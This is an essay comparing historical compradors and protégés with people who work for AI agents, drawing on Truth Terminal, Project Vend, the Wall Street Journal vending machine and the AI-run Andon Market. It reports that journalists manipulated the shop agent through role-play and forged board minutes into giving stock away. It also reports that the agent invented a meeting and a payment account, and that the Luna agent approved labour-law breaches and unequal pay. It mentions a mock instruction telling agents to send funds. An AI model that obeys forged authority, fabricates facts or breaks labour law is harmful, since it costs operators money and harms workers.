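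Ayrey said he did not want to keep the money. In a post quoted in IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, he wrote that he managed the wallet and would pass it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)". A trust for the bot itself would have been shaky, since an AI system cannot be a beneficiary. A foundation avoids this problem because it is a legal person. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in early 2025 that Ayrey had set one up to manage the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, to a private buyer on the condition that the buyer hold them responsibly.

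In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a tool to give any agent a wallet from which it could pay and trade by itself, without a person like Ayrey to send the payment. White, in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, responded with a mock instruction telling such agents to send her everything they had. People had tried this kind of trick on Truth Terminal, and Lazar thought it pointless because only Ayrey could move the funds. Ayrey's control of the funds had been a safeguard, and an operator who removes the human intermediary needs another, such as a spending limit.

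In *When AI Agents Become Crypto Millionaires*, Schmidt, an Austrian lawyer writing for the residence consultancy Henley & Partners, makes the stronger claim that cryptocurrency lets AI agents do without human intermediaries, because a wallet needs no bank account. He is right that an agent can control money this way, since nobody else has to approve a payment if the agent alone holds the key. But the money in the wallet, and any profit from trading it, normally belongs to whoever put the money there. The operator owes the tax, and the operator's creditors can claim the balance.

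Holding the key to a wallet does not give an agent full control of the money in it. Tether and Circle, the companies behind the main dollar-linked tokens, can freeze their tokens in any wallet and have done so at the request of the police. An agent that kept its savings in these tokens could lose them overnight. Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, but its value moves too much for an agent that has to pay rent every month.

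A company could own the money properly, and Argentina may make such companies easier to form. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill for what he calls non-human corporations. Under the bill, AI agents could run a company that signs contracts and holds assets, with or without human shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). BusinessDay points out that the company, not the AI system, would be the legal person. Lawyers told CNA (*Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*) that each company would need a human administrator, who would have to supervise the AI system's decisions.

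Under the bill, the company would pay for any damage the AI system caused. According to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, the people behind the company would risk their own property, and prosecution, only if the harm was intentional. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer she interviewed, doubts that anyone could prove intent when an algorithm had made the decision. The academic proposal behind the bill, by the technology executive Emiliano Kargieman, included insurance, a human committee with joint liability and an off switch. The bill does not specify these, and it was still in committee in late September 2026.

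The administrator of an Argentine company with no shareholders would come closer than anyone in Stockholm to working for an AI system. No person would profit from the business he served, and the company would pay him from its own money. But he could still stop the system, because he would have a duty to supervise it.

### Why foreign protection was worth having

A consul could offer a merchant in Tangier or Smyrna the backing of a government that could defy the local courts and tax collectors and that local officials were afraid to offend. The merchant could get a lawyer or bribe an official without a consul, but could not easily buy that kind of backing.

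The most extreme example began in Canton in October 1856, when Chinese officials boarded a ship called the *Arrow* and arrested twelve of its Chinese crew on suspicion of piracy. The ship's Chinese owner lived in Hong Kong and had registered it there, which entitled it to fly the British flag. The registration had lapsed less than two weeks before the arrests, but the British consul, Harry Parkes, still demanded the men back and an apology. The governor-general returned the crew but would not apologise. The Royal Navy then bombarded the city, and the Second Opium War followed.

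Britain had other reasons for that war, and few protégés could expect anyone to fight for them. They still benefited, because officials remembered such cases and did not want to risk a consul's intervention.

Protection suited consulates as a form of payment because it was worth much more to a broker than it cost the consul. Suppose a broker pays 200 dollars a year in taxes and runs a one in twenty risk each year that an official will seize goods worth 4,000 dollars. Protection from both is worth 400 dollars a year to him. The consul only has to issue a certificate and write an occasional stiff letter, while the sultan loses the 200 dollars in tax. For the same reason, embassies in the Ottoman Empire could sell berats to men who did no work for them.

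Protection is worth less where the local state behaves well. In the example, half of the broker's benefit comes from being protected against arbitrary seizure. A barista in Stockholm faces hardly any such risk, so he would gain much less from a power's offer to shield him from the Swedish courts than someone who expected trouble with the police. Protection of this kind would therefore attract people with something to hide, which should worry a patron who needs trustworthy helpers.

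### What an AI system or its developer could offer

Developers already offer some customers indemnity, a promise to cover their losses. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers whom copyright holders sued over the output of its Copilot products, and to pay the damages, provided the customers had used its built-in safeguards. OpenAI made a similar promise two months later. An operator could write the same promise into its terms for people whom its agents hire, and a careful intermediary would ask for it, but it is conjecture that any agent will bargain this way.

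Employers also pay for legal defence. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, lets a company cover the legal costs of its directors, employees and agents (people who act for it). An AI agent with a wallet could perhaps pay a lawyer's bill for somebody who had helped it, though no such case is known. Cripps' *We were asked to represent a sentient AI* (2026) describes a person seeking legal protection for an AI system instead. The person claimed to act for the system and asked Cripps, a British law firm, to defend it against its creator.

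A developer can give access to a model more easily. Companies routinely let chosen testers and customers use a model before its public release. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some people would value continued access highly. Nobody has shown that a developer uses access to reward people for carrying out an AI system's instructions.

An indemnity compensates an intermediary after a court has ruled against them, whereas a consul could stop the court from trying a protégé. Courts also generally refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse someone for a crime they knowingly committed. An indemnity would not have shortened the prison sentence of Christina Chapman, who kept laptops for North Korean IT workers.

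| What the intermediary would get | Who could provide it | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of claims against him | Developer or operator | For business customers sued over copyright | For a stranger whom an agent hires |
| A lawyer | Developer or operator | For company staff | At an AI system's own initiative |
| Early or special access to a model | Developer | For testers and selected customers | As a reward for serving an AI system |
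| Exemption from local taxes and courts | A state | For protégés in the past and foreign diplomats now | For anyone who serves an AI system |

Even states can no longer freely exempt their local employees from local law, as consuls once did for their protégés. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, an embassy's clerks and drivers who are citizens of the host country have only the immunities that country grants them. A government can still shield its companies abroad. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The change did not exempt those companies' Canadian employees from income tax.

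A company that wanted its human helpers exempt would therefore have to persuade the state where they lived. Argentina's offer to AI companies, which BusinessDay describes as a mix of deregulation, new corporate forms and low taxes, has something in common with the capitulations. The sultans granted these voluntarily to attract trade, and regretted them only when foreign powers had grown strong enough to stretch the terms.

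Milei's government sees no such danger. A defence of the bill from Presidencia de la Nación, the office of the Argentine president, argues that authoritarianism comes from a monopoly of power, which only governments have and companies never will. The East India Company is a counterexample, since it had its own army, taxed much of India and ran courts there. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had the same kind of precedent in mind when he answered Milei. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports his warning that countries granting AI legal personhood could become AI-states, ruled by non-human corporations, rather than company-states.

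The East India Company gained its powers through royal charters, grants from Mughal rulers and several wars, over a century and a half. An AI system would need a state's consent, or a way to threaten the state, to protect its helpers from tax inspectors. Truth Terminal had no such power, and needed Ayrey's permission to answer a message. The idea of an AI system with that power is conjecture, and belongs with the scenarios in which AI systems recruit human allies for a takeover.

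## Local knowledge and the intermediary's pay

Compradors were paid mostly in money, while protégés took much of their reward as protection. A comprador could ask for a lot because he knew things his employer did not. Likewise, how much a human intermediary can charge for working with an AI agent depends on what the agent cannot find out without them.

### What the comprador sold

*三井物産における買弁の廃止と中国人の雇用* (呉 2018), by the historian Wu Qi, includes a pay list from the Shanghai branch of Mitsui & Co., a Japanese trading company. In December 1893 the branch paid its comprador, Jin Yangsun, and two clerks on the trading desk 25 yen a month each. The Japanese manager got 170 yen. But a comprador also took a commission on each deal from both the buyer and the seller, who paid it because they could hardly have dealt with each other otherwise.

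Since the intermediary interpreted for both sides, neither could easily check what he had told the other. He could also profit from knowing prices before his employer, as Chinese wholesalers who sold Mitsui's cotton yarn in Manchuria did. A wholesaler would sell 100 bales at 90 taels, wait until the price fell to 88, and then order the yarn from Mitsui at that price. He kept the difference on top of his commission, and Mitsui never heard about the earlier sale.

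Foreigners also depended on the comprador to tell good coins and notes from bad, but his knowledge of who would pay was probably worth the most. A firm might lose two taels in 90 by misjudging the price of yarn, but it could lose all 90 by selling to a customer who didn't pay.

### A simple model of his pay

Suppose that a deal earns the firm an amount A with the comprador's help, after the firm has paid him what he could earn elsewhere, and an amount B without him. He adds A − B. If he can claim a share s of that, then

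pay = outside wage + s × (A − B)

The last term is his rent, the part of his pay above what he could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a deal earns 100 with the intermediary and 60 without him. He adds 40, so if he and the firm split that equally, he gets 20 and the firm keeps 80. If the firm's staff learn enough to earn 90 on their own, he adds only 10, so he gets 5 and the firm keeps 95. Even if the firm still used him for every deal, it would keep 15 more each time because its staff could do nearly as well without him. So it would be worth spending up to 15 a deal on language lessons, even if the staff never used them to make a sale.

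Competition between compradors has the same effect. If a rival could bring in 95, the first comprador adds only 5 and gains 2.5, even if the firm's own staff have learned nothing. On RentAHuman, where applicants far outnumber jobs, almost anyone hired to hold a sign can be replaced, so the rent is close to zero.

The model assumes that both sides know the figures. A comprador who reported that a deal had earned 90, when it had earned 100, would split 30 with the firm and keep the hidden 10, gaining 25 instead of 20. According to Cox and colleagues, Swire's Shanghai managers suspected something similar in 1921. Their comprador reported a margin of 10 per cent on hiring labourers, but the managers thought it was probably nearer 25 per cent and found this hard to prove.

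Part of a comprador's commission was payment for risk rather than rent, since a comprador who guaranteed customers' debts had to charge enough to cover defaults. Mitsui complained that its comprador in Hong Kong took almost no such risk. On yarn worth 100,000 dollars, he received 750 dollars, 250 from Mitsui and 500 from the buyer. Mitsui, which bore the risk, cleared between 500 and 700. The comprador therefore got between 52 and 60 per cent of their combined earnings, more than the equal split in the example.

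### How Mitsui did without compradors

Takashi Masuda, one of Mitsui's leaders, toured its branches in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Shanghai in the autumn of 1898. He reported that a firm that took on a comprador became his plaything and lost its lifeblood without noticing. Mitsui had already decided to get rid of compradors so that it could deal with Chinese merchants directly. The Shanghai branch dismissed Jin and his staff in July 1899, and Tianjin followed in December 1900, Taipei in June 1901 and Hong Kong in August 1902.

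Cox and colleagues attribute the change to language training. They say Mitsui taught its own staff Chinese, used them in place of compradors, and won a large share of China's textile market after 1900. Mitsui set up two training schemes for young Japanese, in April 1898 and January 1899, but Yamafuji (2009), in *Abolishment of the comprador system*, points out that the trainees were still in training when the Shanghai branch dismissed its comprador. He gives more weight to Japanese employees who had learned the business on the job and were managing particular goods by 1899. He also points to the expense of the comprador, whom Mitsui had to pay as both an employee and an agent.

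Mitsui also hired Chinese employees to do much of the comprador's work. In December 1898, seven months before Jin left, the Shanghai branch created the post of Chinese runner and hired about three men to visit customers and report on the market. One of the branch's runners had come from a native bank and knew people at the others, so he could find out whether a cotton customer was financially sound. Four or five Chinese cashiers took over testing money. The Taipei branch hired seven runners and gave each the line of business he knew best.

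Mitsui was therefore still buying local knowledge from Chinese people, but it had divided the comprador's job among them. A runner at a large Chinese shop in Shanghai earned a good salary of 50 to 60 taels a month, but he had only part of the comprador's knowledge and none of the comprador's control over the staff and the cash. If he left, the firm could replace him. Mitsui stayed on good terms with the men it had dismissed, and in 1902 it joined Jin and others in buying a Chinese cotton mill.

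Yamafuji credits the Shanghai branch's decision to drop compradors with lower costs, more trading partners and a longer-term approach to marketing. Yamafuji's *Organization and Credit Risk Management* also reports that Mitsui's network in China grew from three branches before the war of 1894–95 to eleven after the war of 1904–05. Dropping compradors can explain only part of that growth, because Japan won both wars and gained a great deal of influence in the region.

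Dropping compradors went badly where Mitsui had no substitute for their knowledge. Its office in Amoy (Xiamen) had relied on its comprador to check customers' credit, and business slumped without him. In August 1904 the acting manager in Hong Kong, who was responsible for Amoy, was still looking for a way to bring back a go-between. The Hong Kong branch could not fully do without compradors until 1907, even though the comprador's side had stolen 72 of its 400 tons of coal in 1901.

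Mitsui ended up hiring more compradors in the Taiwanese sugar trade. Small mills, which used water buffalo to crush the cane, needed loans before each season. A comprador lent them an exporter's money and collected the sugar afterwards. Mitsui considered lending directly, but in 1904 its investigator, Matsuda, warned that it would have many poor debtors, nobody to answer for them all, and bad debts everywhere. Each comprador had his own group of mills, so Mitsui tried to win over men who worked for rival exporters. In the model's terms, B was very low, because without the right comprador the firm got little or no sugar from his mills, and a comprador from the next district could not replace him.

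That advantage depended on the small mills. From the 1910s, modern factories displaced them, and an exporter could buy from a factory without a comprador.

### Why Western trading houses were slower

Western manufacturers were nearly as quick as Mitsui. British American Tobacco and Standard Oil, which had the capital, built national sales networks early in the twentieth century. The old trading houses mostly kept their compradors through the 1920s. In 1906 Swire started selling sugar through its own agents in Manchuria, where Japanese competition was strong and compradors were weak. By 1924 it had 199 main agencies and 109 smaller ones in China, but it left the southern provinces to its Hong Kong comprador until 1931.

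Mitsui could probably acquire local knowledge more easily than the British firm Swire. Educated Japanese had studied classical Chinese at school and could make out much of a Chinese business letter, whereas Swire employed up to 13 interpreters to work with its 14 or so foreign inspectors. Profits also made Swire tolerant of its comprador. When the Shanghai managers reported their suspicions in 1921, London replied that if the comprador had helped the refinery to prosper, there was no reason he should not prosper with it.

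A firm that dismissed its comprador also lost his guarantee. Swire's compradors had to cover their customers' defaults in full, while the Chinese managers who replaced them in the 1930s only had to "mediate whole-heartedly". Banks had the most to lose, and even Mitsui's sister company, the Mitsui Bank, employed a comprador after opening in Shanghai in 1917. Cox and Chan write that many Western firms were content to stay in the treaty ports, where they could do well enough without knowing the interior.

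When Swire began selling sugar candy in cartons in 1922, it cheaply reduced the value of its comprador's knowledge by printing the retail price on the packet, reasoning that nobody would pay 11 cents for something marked 10. It also gave the comprador 25 per cent of the net profit instead of a commission on sales, so that he would gain by keeping costs down.

### Written knowledge and knowledge of one place

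Printed prices let anyone read something the comprador knew. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), contrasted scientific knowledge with "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half-empty. People have since written down much of what compradors knew, including exchange rates, wholesale prices and company accounts. Even credit information could be written down. Lewis Tappan's Mercantile Agency, founded in New York in 1841, sold subscribers reports on which merchants paid their debts.

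AI models have learned from an enormous amount of text, and an agent with a web browser can look up more. Their knowledge is thinner where people have written less. For *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025), 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote questions by hand in 116 languages and dialects. Each question describes an everyday problem and offers two solutions, only one of which works, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Many of the questions involve local foods or customs. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with little written material.

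OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) reported on a harder test, with 2,278 questions about Indian life and culture that 261 experts wrote in 12 languages. GPT-5, then the company's best model, scored about 35 per cent. That score understates what the model knew, because OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed. The models that agents use in 2026 are also newer than those in either test.

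Both tests cover things that an expert can write down, so further training could close much of the gap. Prices in one market this week are harder to test, because the answers go out of date almost as soon as someone collects them. A real shop is a better test of whether an agent can cope with information that changes this quickly.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Project Vend was such a shop, and its first phase ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026). It had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The staff called the agent that ran it Claudius. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs, which later opened Mona's café, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

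Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two. It also refused requests for dangerous goods. But the business shrank from 1,000 dollars to just under 800, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business, according to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*.

The agent, Claudius, missed easy profits. A customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost about 15 dollars online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged three dollars for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get the same drink for free, and kept the price when a customer pointed this out. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

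Claudius lost the most money on tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and offered them below cost. The set-up was partly at fault, because the agent could not at first look up what it had paid for its stock.

Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and reducing prices after quoting them, and it gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

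At the end of March, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain exactly what had triggered this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep records on customers, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

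Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused and tripled the number of refunds. It also sometimes spent the night discussing "eternal transcendence" with Claudius. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, and credits much of the improvement to the compulsory checks and better tools.

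The agents also missed legal problems that a local manager might have caught. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered a person who reported shoplifting ten dollars an hour to act as a security guard, well below California's minimum wage. Both rules were in writing, and a model of that generation could probably have explained either if asked, but the agents didn't look them up when they needed to.

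### The newsroom machine

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters tried to outwit it for three weeks. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, describes a cabinet with a fridge attached, a touch screen and no locks. Stern unpacked the deliveries and filled the shelves herself. According to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, the agent started with 1,000 dollars, and a person approved its orders at first, but later it could spend up to 80 dollars at a time on its own.

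The first version used Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then Stern let nearly 70 journalists talk to it. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then invented a company rule and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and must stop charging, so it cut every price to zero.

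Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than 1,000 dollars in debt, although Stern later returned the PlayStation. One morning Stern found a colleague looking for cash beside the machine because Claudius had told the colleague it had left some there.

After a week Anthropic brought in the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Claudius and Cash ended the free offer and refused further discounts until Long came back with two forged documents. One was a PDF that described the shop as a company with a duty to provide fun for the Journal's staff. The other was a set of minutes in which an invented board suspended Cash's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after some argument, and everything was free again.

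Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had lost track of its instructions because the conversation had grown so long. Anthropic offered another explanation after a trial in its own office: it trains its models to be helpful, so they tend to make business decisions as a friend would. The Journal's reporters were trying to break the machine, which most customers would not do. Even so, a comprador's job was to prevent this kind of loss. He knew the people he dealt with, and he often had to pay when a customer did not. A human shopkeeper in that newsroom would have known that Barry ran data journalism and had no authority over the shop.

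Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has instead struggled to cover its costs. One of the company's founders told the Observer that its agent, Luna, handles prices and logistics well, but in May 2026 Luna estimated monthly costs of about 14,300 dollars against sales of 6,000 to 8,000. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report from the news site SFGate, whose visitor found no customers and nothing useful for sale. Luna's choice of stock, which included a history of the atomic bomb, may be partly to blame. A local shopkeeper might have chosen better, but would also have struggled with a rent of 7,500 dollars a month.

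### Who could still ask for more

The model suggests that a person who prevented the newsroom shop's loss would not have earned much extra for long. If he had saved the shop 1,000 dollars, an equal split would have given him 500 above his normal wage. But Andon Labs could have programmed the touch screen to reject any price below cost, whatever the agent had agreed to. That would have prevented most of the giveaways and cost very little, so the shop would have had no reason to pay him the 500 dollars. Anthropic's gains from compulsory checks support the same conclusion.

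Translators and people who find prices or suppliers have already lost most of their bargaining power in the major languages, because an AI agent can do nearly as well without them. They keep more of it in languages with little written material, until the models improve in those languages.

An agent cannot gain legal standing by learning, but the person who lends it that standing will not necessarily be paid well. At the end of 1906 Mitsui wanted to trade in Zhangjiakou, an inland town where foreigners had no right to do business. It hired three Chinese employees to run the shop under one Japanese supervisor, and paid them salaries plus 1 per cent of the net profit. Mitsui could not have opened the shop without a Chinese name over the door, but it had many Chinese traders to choose from, so it could pay far less than it had paid its Hong Kong comprador.

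The sugar compradors of Taiwan were in a much stronger position, because the mills dealt with them personally and nobody else could quickly take their place. Intermediaries who are as hard to replace could still bargain with an AI agent. A produce broker whose growers call him first and a building manager who knows which tenants are about to leave both have this kind of advantage, because people tell them things they would not tell a stranger or put on a website.

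Even they could lose it by answering questions, because an agent can save every answer. Once a shopkeeper tells an agent that the local school closes on Wednesday afternoons, it never has to ask him again, and B has risen for good. But news about which café has stopped paying its suppliers may be useless in a month, and the agent then has to ask again. The Amoy office needed its comprador for knowledge that goes out of date like this, and Mitsui had still not replaced him there after six years of teaching Chinese to its young Japanese staff.

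## Monitoring, cheating and leaving

A firm that relied on its comprador for information about its customers could hardly check what he told it. Because the firm knew so little, he could charge a high commission and could also cheat. A foreign partner usually discovered the cheating only when money was missing.

### What a foreign partner could see

A partner could count the silver in the safe and the bales in the warehouse, and compare invoice prices with what other foreign firms were paying. He could not tell what a tea grower upcountry had actually received, or who owned the company buying his sugar. Even counting the money proved little. Chinese customers often paid with native bank orders, which fell due some days later, and the comprador collected on them. If the comprador collected the silver on Monday and handed it over on Friday, he had the use of it for four days, and nothing looked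 wrong so long as he had it back in time.

Butterfield & Swire suffered a serious default soon after Cheng Kuanying, its first Shanghai comprador, resigned in 1882 to join a Chinese steamship company. Cheng recommended Yang Guixuan as his successor and acted as a guarantor for him. Within about two years Yang had spent company money that he could not repay. The firm pursued his guarantors and had Cheng arrested for the debt when he passed through Hong Kong in 1885. It took Cheng about a year to get free. He knew from holding the post what a comprador there could hide, and he still misjudged Yang, so a foreign partner who could not read the books had little chance of doing better.

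Most of the firms' safeguards dealt with losses after they had happened. The comprador's deposit and his sureties gave the firm something to claim, but neither helped the partners see what he was doing. The sureties had an advantage over a foreign auditor because they were Chinese merchants who could read the accounts and stood to lose money if the comprador stole. Tso, who agreed to back Douglas Lapraik's comprador and then withdrew, had asked for daily checks of the books. Cheng had gone to work for a competitor, so he was less able to watch Yang.

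### When cheating pays

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how a government could keep police officers from taking bribes. Part of their answer was to pay officers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed. The same reasoning gives a condition under which an intermediary will be honest.

Suppose he can gain an amount G by cheating once. Let p be the chance that his principal catches and dismisses him, and let R be all the rent he would then lose over the rest of the job. If he stays honest, he keeps R. If he cheats, he gets G and has a chance of 1 − p of keeping R as well. Honesty therefore pays when

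R ≥ G + (1 − p) × R

which simplifies to

p × R ≥ G

To deter an intermediary from cheating, the chance that he loses the job for it, multiplied by his rent (what the job is worth to him), must be at least as large as the gain. If he could gain 500 dollars, he needs much more rent at stake when the principal can't watch him well. He needs less if he also has to repay the money when he is caught.

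| Chance that the principal catches him | Rent needed if he keeps the 500 dollars | Rent needed if he has to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 dollars | 9,500 dollars |
| 20% | 2,500 dollars | 2,000 dollars |
| 50% | 1,000 dollars | 500 dollars |
| 80% | 625 dollars | 125 dollars |

A comprador's employer belongs near the top of the table because it could seldom see what he was doing. It could rely on his honesty only if the post was worth a great deal to him, which is one reason a firm might have paid him well even when someone cheaper was available. An AI agent that asks a stranger to photograph a shop front belongs near the bottom of the table, or outside it, because it can look at the photograph before it pays.

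A better outside offer weakens the principal's hold on an intermediary even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose an intermediary earns 2,500 dollars a month from an AI agent's operator, could earn 2,000 elsewhere and expects to stay for 20 months. His rent is 500 dollars a month, or 10,000 over the 20 months, which is just enough to keep him honest if the operator has a 5 per cent chance of catching him cheating. If another employer now offers him 2,300, his total rent falls to 4,000, and the operator needs a 12.5 per cent chance of catching him. If the other employer matches his pay, he has no rent left, and the threat of dismissal does not deter him however closely the operator monitors him.

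The remaining rent also shrinks as the end of a job approaches, so a man who plans to leave next month has little to lose by cheating. Becker and Stigler's remedy was a bond that an officer would put up on joining and lose if he misbehaved. The comprador's deposit served the same purpose. If he stood to lose a deposit D as well as his post, the condition became p × (R + D) ≥ G, and D did not shrink as his departure approached.

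The condition leaves out the fact that many people don't steal even when they could get away with it, and that a comprador who cheated also risked his family's name in his home district, which is hard to put into dollars. The condition also depends on how likely he thinks he is to lose his job, which may be quite different from the real chance. An employee in San Francisco in 2026 could reasonably have thought this chance was close to zero, although the manager had security cameras.

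### The shop on Union Street

Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026 at 2102 Union Street, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs signed the lease, gave its AI manager, Luna, 100,000 dollars, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card, and writes to the staff on Slack.

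Luna also did the hiring. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes about 20 interviews over Google Meet, of 5 to 15 minutes each. Luna turned down students of computer science and physics because they had never worked in retail. It kept its camera off, and it told one applicant that it was an AI only after the applicant remarked that there was no face on the screen.

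Andon Labs legally employs the people Luna chose and guarantees their pay. SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that Luna set the women's pay two dollars an hour below that of the man it hired. Under California's Equal Pay Act, Andon Labs, as the employer, has to justify such a difference by experience, seniority or another reason unrelated to sex.

A clerk at Andon Market has far fewer chances to steal than a comprador had, because the comprador kept his employer's silver and the clerk does not handle the shop's takings. An SFGate reporter, whose account Slashdot relayed, was not allowed to buy a drink from the clerk in front of him. He had to order it from the AI, Luna, through a telephone receiver and then tap his card. Screens in the shop display its sales to the dollar.

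Luna also watches the floor through the cameras. According to SUCCESS, it changed the staff handbook after seeing an employee look at a phone during a quiet hour. IEEE Spectrum reports that Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The same clerk sometimes ignores, probably rightly, an order to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop unattended.

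Luna was lenient about time. Andon Labs reported that its agents gave no warning for 27 late arrivals and granted all 26 requests for leave. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report, gives these figures as a joint total for Luna and Mona, though press accounts often attribute them to Luna alone. Luna also approved a seven-day working week for one person, for which California requires overtime pay. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), drawing on Spiegel Online, reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees themselves watched for violations.

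The shop has lost money steadily. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, citing Time, reports a balance of 61,186 dollars five months after the start, down nearly 39,000. The real loss is probably larger, because Andon Labs has almost certainly paid some of the costs from elsewhere. By mid-September, according to etailment, sales had come to about 20,000 dollars, and the Anthropic models that Luna runs on had cost about the same. If Luna's account had covered that bill and five months' rent at 7,500 dollars a month, only about 1,300 dollars of its spending would be left for stock and wages.

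### The dismissal

Luna wrote a handbook with a clear rule on lateness six days before it hired the employee it later recommended dismissing. According to TechFeed, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further ones would bring dismissal. The employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

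The employee tested other limits too. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew its approval, and the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion Luna told the employee to stop, because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Luna had by then lost track of its own handbook. After months of this, Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the handbook and for grounds for dismissal. It found the rule and proposed a verbal warning. Luna went through the whole record only after the researchers pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations, including a written warning. It then recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*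 (2026), Luna advised that someone tell the employee in a conversation. Staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs announced this on 14 August as the first time, as far as it knew, that an AI boss had fired a human. That description is generous to Luna, because the instruction to look for grounds for dismissal was a strong hint, and Luna still needed a second one. The details come almost entirely from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention, and Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool. But the lab had no obvious reason to invent a story in which its agent forgot its own rules.

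To see whether other models would have decided the same way, the lab replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. After someone on X guessed that the older GPT-4o would have kept the employee, the lab tested it too, and it recommended dismissal in 20 per cent of runs. TechFeed reports that the more capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. Three runs per model is a small sample, and because the replays began after the lab had raised the matter, they cannot show whether a model would have raised it unprompted.

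Hiring a replacement went no better. The candidate Luna favoured had missed the first interview and changed jobs often, and Luna took the job changes as a sign of broad experience. In all 21 replays the models recommended hiring this person. When the lab reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, they wanted to check references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it still gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. The lab then insisted on at least one reference and, when none came, did not hire the candidate. Trading houses had been stricter, requiring a new comprador to have a guarantor who, unlike a referee, would pay for his mistakes.

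The dismissal did not make Luna stricter. In July an employee said they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, which Andon Labs had by then moved to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, recorded this as "no issue", according to News Anyway.

### Seeing and acting

The chance p in the honesty condition is the chance that the principal notices the cheating multiplied by the chance that it then acts on it. If a manager notices 80 per cent of offences but acts on only one in ten of those, p is 8 per cent. An employee with 500 dollars to gain then needs 6,250 dollars of rent at stake, compared with 625 if the manager acted on every offence it noticed. If the manager never acts, no amount of rent is enough. Andon Market was much better able to notice cheating than trading houses were, but Luna's mildness removed most of the value of that ability.

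An employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Most people would accept somewhat lower pay to keep an easy job, so the ease is a kind of rent. The employee who kept arriving late therefore had a job worth keeping, but little reason to expect to lose it after eleven late arrivals had gone unrecorded.

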